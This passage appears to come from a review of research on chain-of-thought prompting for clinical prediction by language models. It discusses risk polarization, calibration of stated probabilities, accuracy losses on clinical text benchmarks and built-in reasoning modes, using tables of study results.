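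The sampled frequency, the share of repeated replies that give a particular answer, works with any model but requires many replies and gives coarse estimates. Ten replies can only give risks in steps of 0.1, and a model that answers "yes" 1% of the time will give no "yes" in about nine out of ten sets of that size. Jang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b needed about 30 replies per patient before the sampled frequency had a higher AUPRC than a single stated probability.

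Once a model has written a chain of thought, its answer-token probability is p(yes | record, that chain) and no longer p(yes | record), a point that *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) makes about its own measurements of diagnostic confidence. To estimate the probability given the record alone, a researcher has to sample K chains and average over them:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid \text{record}) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{yes} \mid \text{record}, \text{chain}_k)$$

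Suppose a model writes ten chains of thought about a man with severe pneumonia. Three conclude that he will die, and after each of these the model gives the answer token "yes" a probability of 0.999. Seven conclude that he will survive, and after each of these the probability of "yes" is 0.001. The average probability is 0.30, the same as the fraction of chains that predict death. But a hospital that runs the model once gets either 0.999 or 0.001, depending on the chain.

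It can make sense to condition on the chain when estimating whether an answer is right. Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's chance of solving a problem, which it can estimate before it reasons, from the chance that the answer it has just written is correct. Different replies can contain different answers, so the confidence in each should differ too. But a patient's risk doesn't depend on which chain the model writes. The model draws the chain from the record, so the chain adds no facts about the man, and risks of 0.999 and 0.001 for him cannot both be right.

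### Risk polarization in intensive care

The clearest evidence that reasoning pushes risks to the extremes comes from a preliminary experiment by Jang and colleagues. They asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B to predict in-hospital death for the same 3,228 MIMIC-III patients. Each model answered once with only "yes" or "no" and once after reasoning. The researchers took the larger of the two answer-token probabilities as the model's confidence, so 0.5 meant complete uncertainty.

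Both models' confidence was spread between 0.5 and 1 without reasoning, but clustered near 1 with it. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998, so it gave every patient a risk of either at most 0.0002 or at least 0.9998. Jang and colleagues named this shift risk polarization.

They propose two causes. One is that the rationale often ends in a verdict, such as a statement that the patient is likely to die, so the answer that follows only has to repeat it. They used gpt-oss-120b to check the rationales, and it found a closing verdict in 71.7% of its own and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

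Closing verdicts can't fully explain the high confidence, though. About 28% of the rationales from gpt-oss-120b had no closing verdict, and the model's confidence for those patients was also at least 0.9998. The reasoning in those rationales had presumably already determined the outcome, even without stating it at the end.

The other proposed cause is one-sided reasoning. Jang and colleagues show two coherent replies from ten about the same patient, who comes from another dataset. One lists only signs of decline and predicts death, and the other lists only signs of recovery and predicts survival. To test whether one-sided reasoning matters in general, they added one sentence to the prompt: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide." The risk in the next table is the share of ten sampled replies that predicted death.

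| Model | Prompt | AUROC | AUPRC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard reasoning | 0.760 | 0.288 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Two-sided reasoning | 0.755 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B | Standard reasoning | 0.693 | 0.190 | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-14B | Two-sided reasoning | 0.708 | 0.201 | 0.575 | 0.507 |

The instruction cut the calibration error of gpt-oss-120b by about an eighth and hardly changed that of Qwen3-14B. About 13% of the patients in this dataset died, so predicting a risk of 0.13 for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.115, better than any in the table. Qwen3-14B had a calibration error near 0.58, so it probably predicted death in well over half of its replies.

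Both prompts in this test ask for reasoning, so the test does not compare either with single-step prompting. Jang and colleagues treat the small gain as a reason to train a model to argue both sides, the method their paper is named after.

### Some models commit earlier than others

Polarization also appears outside medicine, but not in every model. Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions and collected 685,000 replies. After being trained to follow instructions, many ordinary models put nearly all the probability on one answer option even when they answered directly. Asking a model to answer directly therefore does not guarantee graded probabilities.

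Results for the reasoning models differed by developer. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, the reasoning settled on one option early, and the answer-token probabilities collapsed onto a single option. With DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning covered several options and included expressions of doubt. Their probabilities stayed spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but they had no access to the developers' training details.

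Qwen3's behavior seems to conflict with the intensive care experiment, where Qwen3-14B did polarize, but the tasks differ. A science question with four options lends itself to considering each option in turn, while reasoning about whether a patient will die can easily become an argument for one side.

Training can damage a model's stated confidence. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers to mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%. But the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, so the confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

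In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose a general explanation for early commitment, which they call hypothesis lock-in. The first few words of a chain act as a guess, and every later word the model writes depends on it. Text supporting the guess accumulates, so the model becomes more confident as the chain gets longer but no more likely to be right.

The idea is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. They used 47 trick questions, mainly with one 8-billion-parameter model, and got usable replies from 574 of 1,368 calls. They report that calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as the reasoning budget grew. But they also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which is impossible if the calibration error is that low.

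### Studies in which reasoning improved calibration

The main evidence in favor of reasoning is *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families. The six sets of test questions covered trivia, mathematics and other academic subjects. Every model had to solve the problem, think about its confidence and then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

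Higher accuracy explains only part of the gain in calibration. On trivia questions, the ordinary model Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 71.8% and a calibration error of 0.129, while a reasoning model built from it had an accuracy of 72.7% and an error of 0.042. Qwen2.5 chose one of two high confidence levels for more than 80% of the questions, but the reasoning model used a wider range.

Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, which should be the cleanest test because the model stays the same. But their results for Qwen3 with reasoning on match those for another model, QwQ, to the third decimal place on every dataset. This is probably a copying error, so 6 of the 36 comparisons look unreliable.

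Their other experiments show more directly what helps. They edited the chains of thought of the reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, then asked it again for an answer and a confidence level. These are the results on the trivia questions.

| Chain the model had before answering | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
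| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

A chain of thought that went straight to its conclusion left the calibration error about as high as no chain at all. The improvement in calibration came from considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps, which one-sided clinical reasoning does not do. Removing phrases that expressed doubt made calibration worse but ranking better, so the two measures again diverged.

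Ordinary models that worked step by step did not become better calibrated as their reasoning went on. On one of the two trivia sets, their Brier scores were best before they had written anything. Their calibration did improve when they were shown three examples of a reasoning model's exploratory style. One of them, GLM-4, cut its calibration error on trivia from 0.150 to 0.029. An instruction to "think step by step" may therefore do nothing for calibration if the model argues straight to an answer.

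Agreement between replies also remains a useful measure of confidence after long reasoning. Müller and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt and used the share that agreed on an answer as the confidence. Of the four methods they tested on long answers, only this one was well calibrated. Stated confidence was generally poorly calibrated, although the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. The answer-token probabilities of these same models collapsed, so a model can look overcertain by one measure and fairly sensible by another.

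### Longer reasoning and a second look

More reasoning improves calibration only when it also improves accuracy. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew by much more.

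They also looked at the questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. The calibration error on these is the average stated confidence, since no answer was right. Extra reasoning raised it by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so the models became surer of wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that forcing reasoning models to keep going, by adding the word "Wait" to the end of the chain, did not reliably improve calibration.

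In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to guess how much confidence experts had placed in statements from the United Nations climate reports, from low to very high, and in evidence that various substances cause cancer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated the experts' confidence more as its reasoning budget increased. Because the study compared the models' answers with expert labels, not observed frequencies, the result shows a drift towards certainty but not miscalibration in the strict sense.

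With web search, accuracy on the climate statements rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. The labels come from published reports, so the search may have found some of them directly. Even so, the result is similar to outcome prediction, where solved examples and reference text helped more than reasoning instructions.

Another common design asks for an answer first and for a confidence in a separate call. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested whether the second call should include the reasoning. With six models from 2024 and a broad set of exam questions, sending the reasoning rather than only the answer letter raised the calibration error. The models then used their confidence to decide whether to answer or refuse when a correct answer earned 1 point and a mistake lost 4 or 8. Leaving out the reasoning gave a better final score in 10 of 12 cases. Reasoning written to reach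 an answer mostly supports that answer, which may be why it makes the answer seem more likely to be correct than it is.

The wording of the second call also affects calibration. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model its earlier reasoning and asked it to rate its confidence in the original answer again. A neutral request made the models more overconfident. A request to look for flaws improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

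### Medical image questions

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, ran the broadest test of prompts on medical material. They asked eight open models, ranging from 2 to 38 billion parameters, questions about X-rays and other scans. They recorded the probability each model stated and the share of 20 replies that agreed.

Chain of thought did little or nothing to improve calibration in the eight models, all of which were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, was right 60.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.3%. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. No prompt consistently improved calibration, and only asking for several guesses with a probability for each helped the stated probabilities somewhat. Overall, sampled frequencies were better calibrated than stated probabilities.

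Correcting the scores afterwards with labelled examples worked far better than any prompt. For the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the calibration error of stated probabilities on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. These questions are about what an image shows, not what will happen to a patient, so they test a different kind of uncertainty.

### Why the studies disagree

The favorable and unfavorable studies differ most importantly in what the probability refers to. In most of the favorable ones, it is confidence in an answer that is already right or wrong, such as the capital of a country. If ten chains agree on such an answer, it is usually correct, but ten chains agreeing that a patient will survive shows only that survival looks likelier than death. If a patient's true risk of death is 30% and every chain correctly picks the likelier outcome, the sampled frequency of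 death is 0. This may explain why using the sampled frequency as the probability worked well for science questions but gave poor risk estimates in intensive care. Asking the model to state a probability avoids the problem, since it can write "30%".

Even when models state a probability, results vary widely with the model and the outcome being predicted. Jang and colleagues also tested three models that reasoned first and then stated a risk, using two public intensive care datasets.

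| Outcome and measure | GPT-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B | Same risk for everyone, equal to the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, calibration error | 0.085 | 0.263 | 0.427 | 0 |
| Death in hospital, Brier score | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.309 | 0.122 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours, calibration error | 0.161 | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0 |
| Sepsis within 6 hours, Brier score | 0.084 | 0.187 | 0.527 | 0.039 |

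GPT-5.1 was the only model that did better than predicting the same risk for every patient, and it did so only for death, which occurred in 14.2% of the patients in that dataset. For sepsis, which developed in 4.0%, all three models did worse than the constant prediction. Their probabilities were probably much too high, as one would expect from reasoning that lists worrying findings and ignores the base rate. A stronger model reduces this problem but does not remove it.

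Language models also seem to overreact to single pieces of evidence. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues that compared models with expert panels on script concordance tests, which involve rating how much a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. The models tended to choose extreme ratings and almost never chose the neutral one, which would mean the finding changes nothing.

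Results on one clinical task may not carry over to another either. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), every answer that GPT-6 Sol gave with a stated probability of at least 0.90 was correct. It gave such answers to nearly all the exam questions but to only 44% of 52 diagnostic cases. The probabilities stated by smaller models run locally did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, and calibration measured on the exam questions did not hold for the cases.

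### Uses that need calibration and uses that need ranking

Calibration matters when someone uses the probability itself: to tell a patient the chance of dying in an operation, to start a drug only when the risk exceeds 10%, or to compare a ward's deaths with the number expected. A hospital choosing which patients a senior nurse visits first needs only the right order, so predicted risks of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three sickest patients work as well as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. For a yes-or-no alert, the right order and a well-chosen threshold are enough, as the brain haemorrhage study by Kuo and colleagues illustrates.

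If reasoning only makes the scores more extreme and keeps the patients in the same order, a hospital with enough past outcomes can correct the scores. In the example of 100 patients, it could replace the risks of 0 and 1 given after reasoning with the observed rates of 0.09 and 0.47. The Brier score would fall from 0.22 to 0.130, which is better than the 0.146 of the direct scores. This correction does not change the order of the patients. When Byun and colleagues corrected their models' confidence with a formula that preserves the order, the calibration error fell sharply and the AUROC did not change.

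No correction can restore an order that the reasoning has removed. The 30 patients at a risk of 1 are tied, so if the nurse can visit only ten of them, she can't use the scores to choose which ten. After reasoning, the scores from gpt-oss-120b are nearly tied for the patients it predicted would die, differing only in the fourth decimal place or beyond, if at all.

Reasoning first can also make a model worse at ranking patients by risk after it has been trained on the outcome. Jang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict death in hospital, giving either the answer alone or a rationale for the true outcome and then the answer. The answer-only version had an AUROC of 0.864 and an AUPRC of 0.534. The version trained with rationales reached 0.838 and 0.431, even with its predicted risk averaged over ten replies. A model trained this way has to pick an outcome before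 it can write the rationale, so much of its uncertainty is gone by the time it answers. Training it on rationales for both outcomes instead raised the AUROC to 0.869 and the AUPRC to 0.564.

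## Why do many models lose accuracy on clinical text when told to reason?

Most language models do slightly worse on clinical text when the prompt tells them to reason first. In the largest study, the average loss was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Larger losses are associated with certain features of the written reasoning, such as greater length, but nobody has shown that any of these features causes the loss. Some of the loss may come from how researchers read and score the answers.

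### 95 models on 87 tasks

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks come from the benchmark in *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which was built from health records, case reports and online consultations. Every model did every task with two prompts. One asked for the answer in a fixed format and forbade any explanation, while the other told the model to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. A model's overall score is its average over the 87 tasks.

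Wu and colleagues count 82 models as scoring lower when they reasoned first, although one of these scored 9.5 both with and without reasoning first. The other 13 models gained at most about 2 points, and ten of them gained less than 1 point, which is close to the uncertainty in each score.

The table shows five of the models, including those with the largest gain (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) and the largest loss (BioMistral-7B). The last column comes from the *BRIDGE* paper, which also tested a direct prompt with five solved examples.

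| Model | Direct | Reasoning first | Direct, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (July 2025) | 34.1 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| BioMistral-7B | 20.4 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

The examples were chosen at random, yet they helped 91 of the 95 models, usually by far more than reasoning hurt. Many of the tasks depend on conventions, such as which phrases in a note count as a symptom, and a model can learn these only from examples. Wu and colleagues did not combine reasoning with examples, add reference passages, or take a majority vote over repeated replies. Their result therefore applies to a bare instruction to reason, which people are most likely to try first.

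### Different wordings, stronger and weaker models

A loss this small could come from the particular wording of the prompts. To check, Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and ran them on four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5 72B and Athene-V2, a variant of Qwen2.5. Reasoning before answering lowered the score in all 20 combinations of model and wording. The size of the loss depended on the wording. Athene-V2 lost 1.2 points with one pair and 3.1 with another. None of the four is a reasoning model, so the check gives little evidence about models like DeepSeek-R1.

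Wu and colleagues also conclude that weaker models lose more. They ranked the models by their direct scores, divided them into fifths and averaged the percentage loss in each. From the strongest fifth to the weakest, the losses were 5.8%, 6.7%, 7.2%, 8.6% and 9.9%. A straight line fits these averages closely (R² = 0.973), but there are only five of them.

The trend also depends on measuring losses as percentages, which make a given loss look bigger when the starting score is low. The individual models' scores give average losses of 2.4, 2.6, 2.4, 2.4 and 1.9 points for the same five groups, so the weakest models lost the least in points. BioMistral-7B, which lost 47% of its score, also raises the percentage loss for the weakest fifth from 7.8% to 9.9%.

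### What the overall score measures

Few of the 87 tasks ask for anything like a clinical score. Four clearly predict an outcome: death and length of stay in MIMIC-III, and death and hospitalisation in Brateca, a collection of Brazilian hospital records. The tasks do not appear to include a points score such as CHA2DS2-VASc or a rating scale such as the MADRS. If reasoning first raised the result on each of the four outcome tasks by 10 points, the overall score would rise by less than half a point. We can therefore learn very little about clinical scores from an overall loss.

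The overall score also averages three different measures:

| Kind of task | Measure | GPT-4o's direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | Accuracy | 69.2 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.4 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 47.9 |
| Extracting events and their details | F1 | 29.1 |
| Extracting named items, such as diseases | F1 | 45.3 |
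| Assigning medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 8.6 |
| Answering patients' questions | Word overlap | 16.8 |
| Summarising notes | Word overlap | 33.5 |

For the extraction tasks, an item counts as correct only if the model finds it and gets all its details right. Word overlap is the fraction of words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Take the tablet with food", the answer "You should have it at meals" scores 0. Reasoning first could change how a model phrases its advice and so lower this score without making the advice worse.

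Replies in the wrong format also affect the average. For most of the classification-type tasks, the researchers replaced an unreadable reply with a random label, and for the others they treated it as empty. A model that reasons well but answers in the wrong format is therefore scored like one that guesses or gives no answer. Some reasoning models often made this error in the study by Kebe and colleagues, so the effect could be large for some models here too.

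### Many models reasoned with both prompts

More than a third of the 95 models are reasoning models, which reason even if the prompt forbids an explanation, so their answers in the "direct" condition also involved reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the comparison is between reasoning alone and reasoning followed by a written analysis.

The researchers tested each of eight sizes of Qwen3 with its built-in reasoning switched off and on, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

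| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Built-in reasoning off, direct prompt | Off, told to reason | On, direct prompt | On, told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| 32 | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 30 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 14 | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 8 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 1.7 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
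| 0.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 18.9 |

With the direct prompt, turning on built-in reasoning raised the score at all eight model sizes, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The instruction to reason did much less when built-in reasoning was off, with three sizes gaining a little and five losing. When built-in reasoning was on, the instruction lowered the score at seven of the eight sizes.

Qwen3 seems to lose accuracy on clinical text because it has to write an analysis in its reply, between the instruction and the formatted answer, and not because of reasoning as such. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points in both modes, far more than the models closest to it in size, possibly because of a formatting problem rather than a failure of reasoning.

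### Longer reasoning and larger losses

Wu and colleagues looked for explanations in the reasoning itself. They first counted the words that four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model Me-LLaMA 70B) wrote before each answer. For each task, they sorted a model's replies by length into ten equal groups and compared each group's score with the model's score on the same notes when it answered without reasoning. GPT-4o's loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% in the shortest group to 15% in the longest, and Me-LLaMA's from about 5% to 22%.

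Using the same notes for both prompts only partly controls for difficulty, even though a hard note should lower both scores. Direct scores also fell as the reasoning got longer, and the same 4-point loss is 8% of a score of 50 but 13% of a score of 30. A model may also write more because a note has confused it, in which case the confusion may explain the lower score better than the length does.

Across models, the pattern reverses. The *BRIDGE* paper compared 21 large models released in 2025 and found that the ones that wrote more when told to reason were more accurate on classification tasks. Those that wrote more were mostly reasoning models, which tend to be better anyway. Neither result shows what would happen if a hospital told one model to keep its reasoning short.

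### Reasoning that covers the note

The second analysis measured how closely the reasoning stuck to the patient's note. A program called cTAKES picks out medical terms in a text and gives each one a standard code, so that "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" count as the same concept. If $C_x$ is the set of concepts in the note and $C_r$ the set in the reasoning, the two measures are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_x|} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|C_r \cap C_x|}{|C_r \cup C_x|}$$

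Suppose the note on the hernia patient contains four concepts: hernia, diabetes, HbA1c and high blood pressure. The model's reasoning mentions diabetes, HbA1c and kidney disease. It covers two of the four concepts in the note, so coverage is 0.5. The two texts mention five concepts in total and share two, so overlap is 0.4. Leaving out high blood pressure lowers both measures, while adding kidney disease lowers only overlap.

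As either measure rose, scores rose and the loss from reasoning before answering shrank. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning has to stay grounded in the note to be reliable. That is plausible, but long, complicated notes could produce the same pattern. They contain more concepts, so the reasoning covers a smaller share of them, and questions about such notes are harder to answer. They probably also take more words to discuss, which would explain the result on length. In addition, cTAKES was built for English, and 52 of the 87 tasks are in other languages.

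An experiment could settle this by telling the model to go through every finding in the note before it answers, but Wu and colleagues did not try that. Krohn-Grimberghe's detailed procedure for reading notes is similar, and it barely helped on medical calculations.

### Numbers and abbreviations

In the third analysis, Wu and colleagues compared the words in reasoning that led to right and wrong answers, using a statistic that stops rare words from looking important by chance. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) and "pft" (pulmonary function test) were more common when the answer was wrong, while names of diseases and treatments were more common when it was right.

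This fits the arithmetic errors that models make on rule-based scores. The count also excluded every word that appeared in the patient's note, so the remaining numbers are ones the model calculated, converted or made up. That makes them more suspect than numbers copied from the record.

However, this analysis does not compare reasoning with direct prompting, so its word lists can't show which of the models' errors reasoning caused. Tasks such as extracting drug doses involve many numbers and are hard with any prompt, so their vocabulary will turn up more often in wrong answers.

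### Hallucination, omission and incompleteness

The last analysis sorts reasoning errors into three types. A hallucination is a claim that the note does not support or that is medically false. An omission leaves out a fact from the note that the task needs, for example by writing "antibiotic given" when the note specifies the drug and dose. Incomplete reasoning breaks off, skips steps or doesn't justify its answer.

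OpenAI's reasoning model o3 checked replies on three tasks based on hospital records, one predicting death and two diagnosing disease. The table shows how often it found each fault. The last column gives each model's average loss over all 87 tasks.

| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Incompleteness | Points lost, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
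| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | 27.5% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 3.0 |

Wu and colleagues name hallucination and omission as the main ways reasoning fails. Omission was rare in the three general models, though, and nearly all the omissions came from Me-LLaMA. Almost all of Me-LLaMA's reasoning was also incomplete. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its training on medical questions instead of patient records.

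Hallucination rates don't match the accuracy losses either. GPT-4o hallucinated a third as often as the next best model but lost the most points. The two sets of figures cover different tasks, so hallucination could still be a cause, but they don't support the idea that reducing hallucinations would remove the loss.

A clinical expert checked 200 of o3's judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the faults it had flagged. This shows that the flagged faults were mostly real, but not how many o3 missed. The researchers also gave o3 the correct answer, and a judge who knows that the patient died will find it easier to spot what the reasoning left out. The expert also pointed out that the model had treated a past illness as a current one, a fault that could easily occur in clinical scoring.

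### A medical model on exam questions

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report a larger loss for MedGemma, Google's open medical model. They gave the 4-billion-parameter version 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model got 47.6% right when asked for only the answer letter and 41.9% when told to think step by step. Reasoning turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right.

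In one case, the model recognised organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote. It then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan think that a model trained on medical text has already learned patterns of clinical reasoning, and that spelling out the steps overrides those patterns.

Some of the loss may come from how the study shortened replies and extracted answers from them. The study cut off every reply at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and its program took the first valid answer in the reply. A model that goes through the options in order begins with option A, so the program can record A before the model reaches a conclusion. In the study's main example, about a white patch in a baby's mouth, the reasoning starts with "A) Tuberculosis", describes it as rare in children and is cut off while discussing option B,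 but the recorded answer is A. In the two other examples printed in full, the recorded wrong answer is also A. The share of A answers rose from 45.9% with the direct prompt to 52.3% with reasoning, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time.

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that unreadable replies can't explain the gap, since they made up only 2.1% of replies with reasoning and 1.4% without. But a reply that breaks off after mentioning option A would count as readable.

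In their other tests, the model changed its answer 59% of the time, on average, when they rearranged the options. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 27%, about what guessing would give, when the correct answer moved to a new position. Yet average accuracy was 45% in a separate test of 1,000 questions that also varied the order. These results are hard to reconcile, and a fault in marking the rearranged questions could explain the difference.

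Sadanandan and Behzadan got their highest accuracy, 51.8%, by taking the answer letter with the highest token probability instead of having the model write an answer. This was 4 points higher than with the direct prompt and 10 points higher than with reasoning first.

Wu and colleagues also included the same small version of MedGemma among the 95 models they tested. On their tasks, it lost only 0.9 points when told to reason, from 29.4 to 28.5. Five solved examples raised its score there to 37.5, whereas three examples cut its accuracy on the exam questions to 35.7%. Exam questions are therefore a risky basis for conclusions about clinical notes, even for the same model.

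### Notes on which the instruction helped

In two studies of clinical notes, telling models to reason helped with some categories and not with others. *Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports* (Danhauser, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 invented letters in German from children's hospitals. Each prompt included four solved examples. For four categories that seemed likely to benefit from reasoning, the study compared the ordinary JSON output with one that had fields for reasoning steps before the answer.

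Reasoning helped with the child's age in years and in months, and with whether the child could join a study of infections in children aged 2 to 5. It did not help with listing the medical specialties involved, so the researchers dropped it for that task. Age has to be calculated from two dates, and eligibility requires checking two criteria together, much like a rule-based score. Listing the specialties is closer to labelling. The researchers chose the prompt on the same letters they used for their results, so the results may slightly overstate how well it works.

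Even with reasoning, the best model, GPT-4o, got the age in months right only 72.5% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 81.1 when it decided on study eligibility itself, but 97.5 when a program combined its separate answers on age and infection. Qwen2.5 32B did slightly worse with the program.

Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026), in *clickBrick prompt engineering*, tested two open models on real admission notes for 100 patients from a psychiatric ward in Dresden. The models decided whether each patient had each of 12 problems, such as depression, mania or suicidality. Three raters had already labelled the notes. The researchers started with a plain question and added, one at a time, a professional role, a definition, labelled examples and finally "Think step by step!". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

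For Llama 3.1 70B, the step-by-step prompt was the most accurate for seven of the 12 problems and not significantly different from the best prompt for three more. But other prompts scored higher on the three problems that are most dangerous for a ward to miss. A prompt with three examples was more accurate than the step-by-step prompt for aggression and self-harm, and the plain question did best for suicidality. A second reasoning prompt, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, was the worst of all the prompts for three problems.

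Choosing the best prompt for each problem raised Llama's average balanced accuracy from 76.4% with the plain question to 82.8%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the prompts on the same 100 notes they used to measure accuracy. The raters also disagreed on some labels, with kappa ranging from 0.73 for aggression and suicidality down to 0.18 for self-endangerment.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wu and colleagues. The Dresden prompt defined the problem and showed examples before asking for reasoning, and each answer was a single yes or no. In the larger study, the models had to reason without examples and often had to put their answers in a complicated format. The choice of model also mattered. The second model in Dresden, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, and no prompt beat the plain question on 11 of the 12 problems.

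## Does the instruction still matter for models that reason by themselves?

An instruction to reason usually changes little when the model already reasons by itself, and it sometimes lowers accuracy. Turning on built-in reasoning can matter more. In clinical tests from late 2025 and 2026, it raised scores by 7 to 10 points on some tasks and lowered them slightly on others, and it made replies longer and slower.

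### Built-in reasoning and requested reasoning

An ordinary model writes out steps because the prompt asks for them, while a reasoning model does so because its developers trained it to, typically by rewarding chains of thought that end in correct answers. A reasoning model's steps go in a separate block before the reply, and the user may see only a summary of them or nothing. Some products offer both behaviours under one name. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) explains that GPT-5.2's "Instant" mode uses few tokens for reasoning and answers quickly, while its "Thinking" mode uses more for intermediate steps.

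Reasoning models also write a different kind of reasoning from ordinary models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared the two across seven model families. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of replies, against 3% to 15% for ordinary models, and acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85%, against 4% to 28%. Ordinary models also stop sooner. In *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), they used only about 500 to 1,000 tokens on medical questions even when allowed more. Telling an ordinary model to "think step by step" therefore produces a short and fairly direct argument, while a reasoning model already does more than that without the instruction.

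### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A researcher can add an instruction to reason or switch the model's thinking mode on. For the hernia patient who needs an ASA class, this gives four combinations:

| Thinking mode | Prompt | What the model writes before the class |
|---|---|---|
| Off | "Write only the number" | Nothing |
| Off | "Assess each condition, then give the class" | Visible reasoning |
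| On | "Write only the number" | Built-in reasoning |
| On | "Assess each condition, then give the class" | Built-in reasoning, then visible reasoning |

With the thinking mode on, the instruction only makes the model write a second assessment.

A model told to give only its answer may still reason first. In February and March 2026, Cirkel and colleagues tested 13 models on the German licensing examinations and told all of them to return a single letter, but ten had built-in reasoning switched on at its highest setting. GPT-5.4 was therefore using reasoning when it scored 98.0% on the text questions of the second examination. Of the three models that got the two-call reasoning prompt, Ministral 3, the smallest, gained the most. The study does not show what the same prompt would do for a reasoning model.

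Earlier results suggest that the instruction would do little for these models. In the 95-model study by Wu and colleagues, it lowered the scores of seven of the eight Qwen3 sizes when their thinking mode was on. By contrast, a staged prompt slightly improved o3-mini's scores in the PHQ-8 study by Teng and colleagues, but that prompt also listed what to look for.

### Complications after surgery

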